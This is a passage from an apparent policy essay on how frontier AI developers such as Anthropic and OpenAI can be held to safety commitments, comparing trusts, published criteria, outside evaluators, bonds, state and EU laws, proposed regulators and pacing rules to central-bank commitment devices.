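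Other decisions were less restrained. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts its own interests and sometimes does not. One would expect this of a developer that has discretion and cares about both safety and its position in the race.

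Amodei still regards a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise has the same form as the pause of 2023, but includes no test for when it applies. Anthropic has also said that in January it may extend the current delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. An extension would be stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks, especially if a rival has released a better model by then.

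## Devices a developer can adopt by itself

Anthropic's leaders chose to delay pretraining in November 2026, and they are free to choose differently next time. A developer that wants to bind its future leaders can, without waiting for a law, publish criteria for its decisions or give some power to people with other interests. As with a central bank, the strength of such a device depends on who can undo it, how fast, and what they would lose by doing so. It also depends on whether outsiders would notice a breach.

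### Criteria that the company can rewrite

Published gate criteria correspond to a policy rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the web page on which the company logs changes to its safety framework, lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of which took effect within about three months in 2026. Outsiders can easily notice a rewrite, because the company keeps old versions online and marks the changes in several of the new ones. But a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it, and the company usually faces no more than some criticism for the change.

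Publishing a rule also helps improve it. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified that the phrase meant capabilities.

Outsiders can spot a change to a company's policy more easily than a breach of it. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its first policy in several ways. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Outsiders could hardly have discovered these lapses, so Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But it also decided for itself that they posed minimal risk, and it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval from three months to six. Its reason, to avoid rushed tests, was sensible. Still, a company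 that judges its own lapses can loosen a rule each time it misses a deadline.

Anthropic could identify the late tests because the policy specified a numerical testing interval. If the policy had required only "regular" tests, nobody could have called them late. Employees are often the only people who can notice such lapses, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave them more channels for reporting possible violations, including informal inquiries.

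The gate example without a rival shows how much the visibility of a breach matters. By breaking its promise, the developer gains 2 now but loses 4 at the next gate if people find out. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the expected loss is only 1.2, so even a developer that cares as much about the next gate as about this one will break its promise. If the chance is 80%, the expected loss is 3.2, and the developer keeps its promise as long as it gives the next gate at least 63% of the weight it gives this one.

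### Marking its own work

Risk reports and public goals rely on reputation. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes a concession by Anthropic's chief executive about the company's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Even a long, thorough report may leave out the finding that would have stopped a release.

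Goals with deadlines are easier to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to build an internal method for getting past its own filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of outside searches between April and September. This is a good kind of goal because Anthropic fixed the standard in advance and did not control how well the outsiders would do. However, Anthropic both chose the goal and graded the result. Similarly, New Zealand's central bank relied on its own measure of inflation in 1995.

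Meeting such a goal reveals little about what a company would do at a gate where it has much to lose by holding back a model. Suppose outsiders think there is an even chance that a developer is careful. If careful developers meet a goal like this 95% of the time and careless ones 80%, meeting it raises that probability only to 54%. If careful developers hold back a valuable model after inconclusive tests 90% of the time and careless ones 20%, holding one back raises the probability to 82%. Backus and Driffill's ordinary central bank imitates a tough one because it gives up little by doing so, and a careless developer might meet its easier goals for the same reason.

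Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards its charter. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the report that she would not expect anyone to take that progress on faith. The report ends with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, which gives the trustees a regular chance to disagree in public.

### Anthropic's trustees and founders

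The trust is Anthropic's main attempt at delegation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trust holds a special share, Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board of directors. Its trustees hold no equity in the company, so they do not profit when a model is released early, much like a central banker who gains nothing from a boom.

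*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four current trustees and one empty seat. The trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, they are independent of the company's profits but are not the equivalent of Rogoff's inflation-averse central banker.

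Rogoff's banker also sets the interest rate himself, whereas the trustees choose directors, who oversee the executives who make the decision at the gate. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy.

In the gate example, the company gains 2 and outsiders lose 10 if it expands after inconclusive tests. A decision-maker would hold back if they gave outsiders' losses more than a fifth of the weight they gave the company's gains. If a rival would take customers worth 7 while the company waited, expanding would be better for the company by 9 instead of 2, and the weight would have to exceed nine-tenths. Trustees may well care that much about outsiders, but this affects the outcome only if they find directors who agree with them and those directors hear about the decision in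 time.

Since April 2026 Anthropic's policy has required the company to brief the trust regularly. The trust may also request an external review of a risk report, and it approves the reviewers. These powers address the problem of a company judging itself, but they are part of a policy that Anthropic has already rewritten many times.

The trust has also not always held the board majority it is entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but as of early October it had not replaced one of its directors, who had resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, with the chief executive normally able to break a tie. The post also reports that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve for 14 years, so one who makes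 an unpopular decision has much longer before anyone can decline to reappoint them.

Anthropic's seven founders hold the other special share, Class F, through a company they own together. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The filing, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Class F protects them from shareholders who prefer an early release to a safe one, since public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of these votes. It does not protect against the founders' own temptation to release early, and the founders include the people who will be running the company when a model reaches the gate.

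If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their share follows the public shareholders' votes. Investors could therefore make the decision when the founders seriously disagree about safety. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their joint company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust will run Anthropic after that.

McCallum's objection that delegation only moves the temptation elsewhere applies here too. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through another class of shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that they lose these shares if they go to work for a rival, so a researcher who leaves for a competitor in protest at a broken promise gives up a vote on the trust's future. Most of the people who can overrule the trust would gain from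 an expansion, although the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

Insiders still could not overrule the trust quietly. Both groups would have to agree, and a listed company has to disclose changes to its charter, so the public would learn that insiders had stripped a former Federal Reserve chair of his powers. The listing also made the arrangement easier to inspect. In October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement as an exhibit to its filing.

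### OpenAI's board, before and after 2023

OpenAI's board tested such powers in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit with full legal control of the company, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors also pressed for Altman's return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

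Nobody disputed the board's right to dismiss the chief executive, but using it threatened to destroy the company because staff could rebuild it elsewhere. Central bank laws do not have this weakness, since a finance minister who dislikes the governor cannot move the currency to another central bank. The episode is a less direct test of safety gates, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. Staff might have been more divided if the board had kept the chief executive and delayed a dangerous model.

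OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release. On paper, this power to stop a release directly is stronger than any power Anthropic's trust has. OpenAI's arrangement is weaker in two other respects. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so they were largely supervising themselves. The Foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares, so a costly delay reduces the money it can spend on its charitable work.

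When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its own managers announced and defended the delay. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether the committee would overrule managers who wanted to release a model.

A committee also depends on what the staff below it report. In 2024 Caputo described how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed tests of dangerous capabilities, was supposed to inform the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. They rotated every year and had no protection from dismissal. If the group decided that a danger was not real, it could recommend doing nothing, and the board might have had no other source of information.

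Caputo proposes giving the group protections borrowed from independent agencies. The board would have to ratify appointments, the company could not remove members at will, and a separate fund would pay for the group's work so that its budget did not depend on the company's growth. The Federal Reserve has all three protections in some form. The Senate confirms its governors, the president needs cause to remove them, and the Fed pays its costs from interest on the bonds it owns.

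These changes would help most with getting bad news reported, because a tester who cannot lose her job for disclosing a failed test has less reason to call it inconclusive. The changes would help less if the board itself wanted to expand, since a board that can grant protection from dismissal can usually revoke it. Caputo accepts that such teams would slow decisions and that outside regulation would still be necessary.

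### Evaluators and a two-week wait

A developer can address the problem of self-assessment more directly by letting outsiders inspect its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators are to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The first evaluators had begun work by the end of November.

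This resembles fixing an exchange rate instead of the growth rate of the money supply, because a breach is easier to see. With the numbers used earlier, raising the chance of detection from 30% to 80% would be enough for a fairly patient developer to keep a promise that would otherwise be worthless. Evaluators would also see how many times the company had repeated a test before the model passed.

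Invited evaluators cannot stop a release. Management still decides what to do with their findings, and it can end the arrangement. Unlike a bank supervisor, whom the bank cannot dismiss, an invited evaluator may hesitate to publish something that would end its access. The device therefore works only to the extent that evaluators are free to speak, including about why they left.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to the terms quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to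 put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow longer.

The fourteen-day wait is like Friedman's fixed growth rate for money. It applies whatever the test results, so nobody has to estimate a danger or interpret an ambiguous result, and a company under pressure has fewer judgements it can distort. Management still decides which models advance the frontier, when training has ended and whether a project is research into capabilities or into safety. It also decides what happens after the wait, because the model does not have to pass any test.

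Häggström considers a 14-day wait almost meaninglessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that rapid self-improvement would require six more generations of Claude. Six waits add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. He is right that this would not hold back self-improvement for long. The wait may be more useful for discovering that a new model behaves badly before it has helped to build its successor. That benefit depends on what staff and evaluators do during the two weeks.

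| Device | Monetary counterpart | Who can undo it | How fast | At what price | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Policy rule | The company | At once | Criticism | A rewrite, yes; a lenient reading of a test, rarely |
| Risk reports and goals | Reputation | The company | By the next report | Some loss of trust | A missing report, yes; an omission, rarely |
| Anthropic's trust | Delegation | Founders and employees together | After a vote | A public conflict with the trustees | Yes |
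| OpenAI's safety committee | Delegation | The Foundation's board | After a vote | A dispute with the states that approved the restructuring | Its abolition, probably; its silence, no |
| Embedded evaluators | A target that is easy to check | The company | At once | Explaining why they left | Yes, if they are free to speak |
| The 14-day wait | Fixed money growth | The company | At once | Very little | Only through staff or evaluators |

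### Proposal: notice before a gate changes

A developer can undo most of these devices immediately. Clayton and Schaab show that a central bank can safely change its target if it does so one period ahead. Similarly, a developer could promise that any looser gates will take effect only after a year, while stricter gates apply immediately.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic called the change minor, but made it in the same month that it first put the standard into effect. If the change had required a year's notice, Anthropic would have had to meet the broader standard or hold back its new model.

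With twelve months' notice, the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 would have stayed in force until February 2027. It would still have applied in November, when the company declared that it had met its threshold for AI research. With six months' notice, it would have expired in August. Karnofsky's argument about incentives implies that Anthropic might also have been slower to make that declaration if doing so could have stopped its work. A delay prevents a developer from rewriting a gate immediately, but it doesn't ensure that the test results are read honestly, so it works best alongside outside evaluators.

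The clause that creates the delay would need the same protection. Otherwise the developer could delete it one day and loosen the gate the next. The developer could write the clause into its charter, which is harder to change than a web page.

A year is a long time to keep a bad rule when models improve this fast. The developer could let an independent body such as the trust approve urgent changes sooner, with published reasons, but the notice requirement would then be only as firm as that body. Competition also limits what the requirement can do. A developer that stands to lose 7 by holding back would give notice immediately and be bound only for the year. It might accept that more readily than an open-ended promise, unless a rival could take the whole market during that year.

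### Proposal: a bond that the developer can lose

Walsh's contract makes a central banker pay for inflation. A developer could similarly post a bond with a third party and forfeit the money if it expanded without passing its gate. The bond would deter a breach if it were worth more than the developer would gain from one. In the gate example, that gain is 2 without a rival, 5 with a weaker rival and 9 with the strongest rival. A developer facing the strongest rival would refuse to post a bond that large.

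A developer might be able to afford a large enough bond. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise that by 10%, holding it back for six weeks would cost about $0.8 billion in sales. The company had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford a bond several times as large as the lost sales. Waiting would cost much more if customers left for good. Some of the company's contracts also give it a reason not to wait, since Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

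Because of the incentive Karnofsky described, the developer should not be the one to judge whether it has committed a breach. The trigger should also be something an evaluator can establish as a fact, such as "released the model before the agreed test was complete" or "used the model for capability research on day nine". A trigger such as "released an unsafe model" would lead to years of argument.

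One advantage of a bond over an absolute promise is its built-in escape clause. If a model were urgently needed in an epidemic, the developer could release it and forfeit the bond. But this also lets a rich company treat the bond as a fee. The loss would also fall mainly on shareholders, whereas in Walsh's contract it falls on the person who makes the decision. Including some of the executives' own shares in the bond would bring it closer to Walsh's design.

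It also matters who receives the money. A developer that cares about safety would hardly mind forfeiting its bond to a safety charity it already supports, and a rival that stood to receive the money would have a reason to allege breaches. Paying the bond to a public treasury avoids the first problem and most of the second. After a breach, the developer would have to post a new bond before the next gate, because money it has already lost can no longer deter it.

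## Devices held by governments, courts and competitors

If a developer would lose 7 to a rival by holding back at the gate, it gains 9 by breaking its promise, so only a penalty above 9 would stop it. It would not accept such a penalty alone, because it would then get −1 instead of 2. If a law imposes the penalty on both developers, neither expands or loses customers, and each gets 6. The penalty must still exceed 9, but both developers now have a reason to accept it. If regulators caught only one breach in three, the penalty would have to exceed 27.

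### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If a developer breaks its framework, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

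The law therefore turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still chooses what to promise. Its framework has to describe how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards, and does not have to include any particular threshold or a promise to stop. The company can also rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days after a material change. It could apparently loosen a requirement, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when the law was already in force, and publicly gave its reasons, which is all the law requires.

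The fine is also small. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million is about eight minutes of sales. If holding back a model for six weeks would cost $0.8 billion, as estimated earlier, the state would have to prove 800 violations to cancel the gain from not waiting.

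SB 53 may do more to expose breaches than to punish them. It forbids materially false statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It also protects employees who assess safety risks and report violations to the authorities. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, which weakens it if a company hires outsiders to do its testing.

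New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the company's framework said. The final law omits this ban.

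The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it define in advance how much risk they will accept, and agree not to proceed if a model exceeds that limit. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to order it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with sales of $67 billion a year, which is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the maximum fine is about $2 billion. Rewriting its own framework does little to protect a developer from these penalties, because the duty to reduce risk comes from the Act. But the Commission has to decide whether safeguards are adequate, often from the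 same inconclusive tests that developers struggle to interpret.

### Deception, harm and misled investors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a law specific to AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A developer that tells customers it tests every model before release, and then skips the tests, may be deceiving them. If it openly changes its policy first, the FTC usually has no false claim to punish.

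An older privacy case suggests an exception. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information, but it later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. In 2004 the FTC charged that this was unfair, even though the company had published the new policy. The same principle could protect people who relied on a safety promise before a developer withdrew it. It would be harder to apply, because what a customer gave up by trusting a promise to pause is harder to identify than the data a customer handed over.

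The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each later violation. An order that required a developer to apply a particular gate before deployment would be a strong commitment device, since the company could not rewrite it. But the president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so enforcement may depend on the company's relationship with the White House.

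Liability for harm can restrain a developer that has made no promise. If courts make the developer in the gate example pay for the whole expected harm of 10 to outsiders, it holds back even against its strongest rival, because 10 exceeds the gain of 9. If it has to pay for less than 90% of the harm, it expands. It may pay less than the full amount because victims may be unable to prove that a model helped an attacker, and because a catastrophe could bankrupt it long before it had paid everyone. Liability may also discourage ambitious frameworks if courts treat a broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

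*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers with relief from liability. A developer could choose to be inspected by a private body that the government has authorized. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards to stop them from attracting business by lowering their standards. A developer might accept inspection without waiting for its rivals if the protection were valuable enough. In the gate example, the certificate would have to be worth more than 9 for the threat of losing it to make a developer hold back against a close rival. If a certifier made a mistake, some of the harm would fall on victims who could no longer sue.

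Companies can also be liable to investors whom they mislead about something important. This encourages accurate disclosure more than safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning would make it harder for shareholders to argue that the company had hidden the danger. Shareholders also have no claim if the company breaks a safety promise and they profit as a result.

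| Device | Punishes breaking one's own framework? | Does rewriting it first avoid the penalty? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes the change and its reasons | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Indirectly, if the breach leaves risks uncontrolled | No | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
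| US deception law | If the company misled customers | Usually | An order, then fines for violating it |
| Liability for harm | Only as evidence of carelessness | No | Compensation, up to what the company can pay |
| Securities law | If the company misled investors | Usually | Investors' losses |

### Who would decide at the gate

These laws mostly leave the release decision to the developer and punish the developer afterwards. A government that can block a release does not need to calculate the right fine, just as a law against building on a flood plain works without a promise not to build levees.

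The American government has already blocked models without a settled procedure. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary federal review before release. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. These decisions were purely discretionary, and neither developers nor the public could have predicted the outcome from a published test.

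Three major proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer in December 2026. None has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A bill that Anthropic circulated would instead require the government to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. If tests were inconclusive, a release would probably go ahead under Anthropic's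 bill, while the MONITOR Act would give the government more room to stop it.

A government with the power to block models may be tempted not to use it. Once a company has spent billions on a model and the army or large employers are waiting for it, refusing approval is hard, much as refusing to build levees is hard once families live on a flood plain. Developers who foresee this have less reason to prepare safeguards in time. So it matters who decides whether to approve a model and who can overrule them.

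Thomas proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Every developer with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to follow the body's rules, and even models for internal use would have to pass its tests. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board by two or three, and only the board could remove them. A federal supervisor would approve the rules and could write its own if the body missed a deadline. Disputes could go to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court. A levy on companies that provide computing power would pay for the staff, some of whom might earn $1 million a year.

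Google and the head of its AI laboratory, Demis Hassabis, support a similar body. Under Google's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding with banks paying for the credit ratings of their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They add that independent evaluators can examine only what companies let them see. They propose funding safety standards with money from outside the industry, and using multi-year agreements to combine funding for the wider system with guaranteed access to models, so that companies could not quietly withdraw either.

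Expertise is a harder problem, because most people who can test these models work for the companies that build them. The science of testing is also unsettled. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a single model at a single time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related objection that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law depend on earlier steps that the blueprint does not spell out.

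The Cato Institute argues that a single powerful private regulator would not stay private. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in, but in 1975 it gave the SEC much more control over their rules. A federal appeals court has since found that FINRA probably cannot use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC reviews the case. A body that could keep a model off the market would face the same constitutional problem, and the reviews needed to solve it could eliminate the body's main appeal, its speed. Cato would create several specialized evaluators, such as one for cyberattacks and one for biological risks, each under an existing agency. Only government agencies could impose penalties or block models. This addresses the legal problem, but companies might look for the most lenient evaluator.

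In Thomas's view, formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one federal agency over another, because the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The Supreme Court has so far exempted only the Federal Reserve. Thomas therefore relies on the private board for protection from political pressure, though the supervisor could still veto candidates for the board and impose its own rules.

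Even if the courts allowed such an agency, Congress would have trouble defining its goal. A central bank can have instrument independence because elected politicians give it a number to aim for. Without an agreed measure of catastrophic risk, Congress could tell an AI agency only to keep models acceptably safe. The agency would then have goal independence, because it would decide how much danger the public should accept. The theory of inflation bias gives no good reason to grant an agency that power.

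A weaker device is a public watchdog with no power to block anything. Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022) discusses Britain's Climate Change Committee, which advises the government and reports on its progress. A government could weaken the committee by cutting its budget or leaving seats empty, but would suffer politically because people respect it. Such a watchdog would make broken promises more visible but would not remove the gain of 9.

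### Rules for the pace of development

The economist Li Gan built two models of what a regulator should require if it could enforce a rule. Both use the scenario from the racing model described earlier, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. A company uses half its computing power to improve its AI models, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers. Danger comes from each month that a capable model is in use and from each step to a more capable one, and safety research lowers all later danger.

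In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan compares six rules, four of which appear in the table. The last column shows how each rule changes the chance of catastrophe under ten assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | What the regulator must observe | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers | What the company uses its computing power for | −15 to −71 |
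| A pause in which computing power moves to safety | That work on capabilities has stopped | −21 to −68 |
| Using only older models for research | Which model researchers use | +12 to −36 |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | The risk itself | +24 to −74 |

The first three resemble an instrument rule such as Taylor's, because they fix something the company controls. A risk ceiling is more like an inflation target. If safety research is less productive than expected, fixed shares leave the timetable unchanged but the danger higher. A ceiling limits the danger by lengthening the delay, from 12 months at the assumed productivity to 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A government that fears a foreign rival would be tempted to abandon the ceiling long before the delay ended.

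Slowing down can increase the danger, because dangerous models are then in use for longer. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

In the model's most effective plan, the company starts by putting all its computing power into safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples over that year, so it can then repeat the original development path with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and use the rest for more safety research. Every milestone arrives a year late. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. However, customers receive nothing for 30 months, which few governments would tolerate. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level, 7.5 months of safety research are enough to keep to the ceiling. Customers then get 39% of the computing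 power during development and lose about 4% of the value of five years' service.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks who should give up computing power for safety, and when. With a fixed limit on what customers lose, raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% by taking computing power from them cuts the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Starting with more than a third of computing power in safety and then reducing that share cuts the chance to 51% for the same loss to customers. Taking computing power from capability research becomes the better choice if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of the total after development is complete.

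The same paper tests rules that the regulator must fix before it knows how safety research works. It considers 13 possibilities and picks the constant shares whose worst result is closest to what an informed regulator could have achieved. In ten of the 13, the regulator's ignorance adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If safety research also makes models more capable, ignorance adds as much as 5.9 points in the main case where customers can use all the computing power freed at the end of development, because an informed regulator would have demanded more safety work.

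This gives limited support to simple rules set in advance. The informed regulator in the comparison also has to choose constant shares, so the result does not measure the value of adjusting policy as evidence arrives. The two models share an author and a scenario, so neither independently confirms the other. Both also assume that companies obey, but fixed shares would be hard to enforce because a company could label capabilities research as safety work.

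### Agreements between competitors

Developers could try to bind one another without waiting for a law. Basu describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

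Gan's model of racing companies suggests why audits may achieve less than a common limit on speed. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the companies would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. The model exaggerates this shift to capability research, because its companies lose nothing by abandoning their customers. A common limit on speed alone would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6%, and both measures together would cut it to 4.1%. If fear of a foreign rival meant the common limit could delay development by at most 12 months, the chance would be 47%.

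Antitrust law is an obstacle to private agreements on the pace of deployment. Competitors that jointly delay their products reduce what customers can buy, as cartels do. Ball warns that companies may risk breaking antitrust law even by sharing some safety information directly, and suggests that a government or private body collect it instead. Thomas proposes that Congress create an exception for cooperation on safety. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability. An exception that covered agreed tests and delays, but not prices or customers, would leave less room for a cartel.

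An American agreement would not bind developers in China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause development and monitor each other. The pause can last only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In one example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. To last longer, an agreement would probably also have to limit the number of chips.

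*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on research as well as with controls on chips. It notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors can focus on those computers and people. But AI systems are likely to take over much of this research, and inspectors cannot interview them about a secret project as they could a team of scientists.
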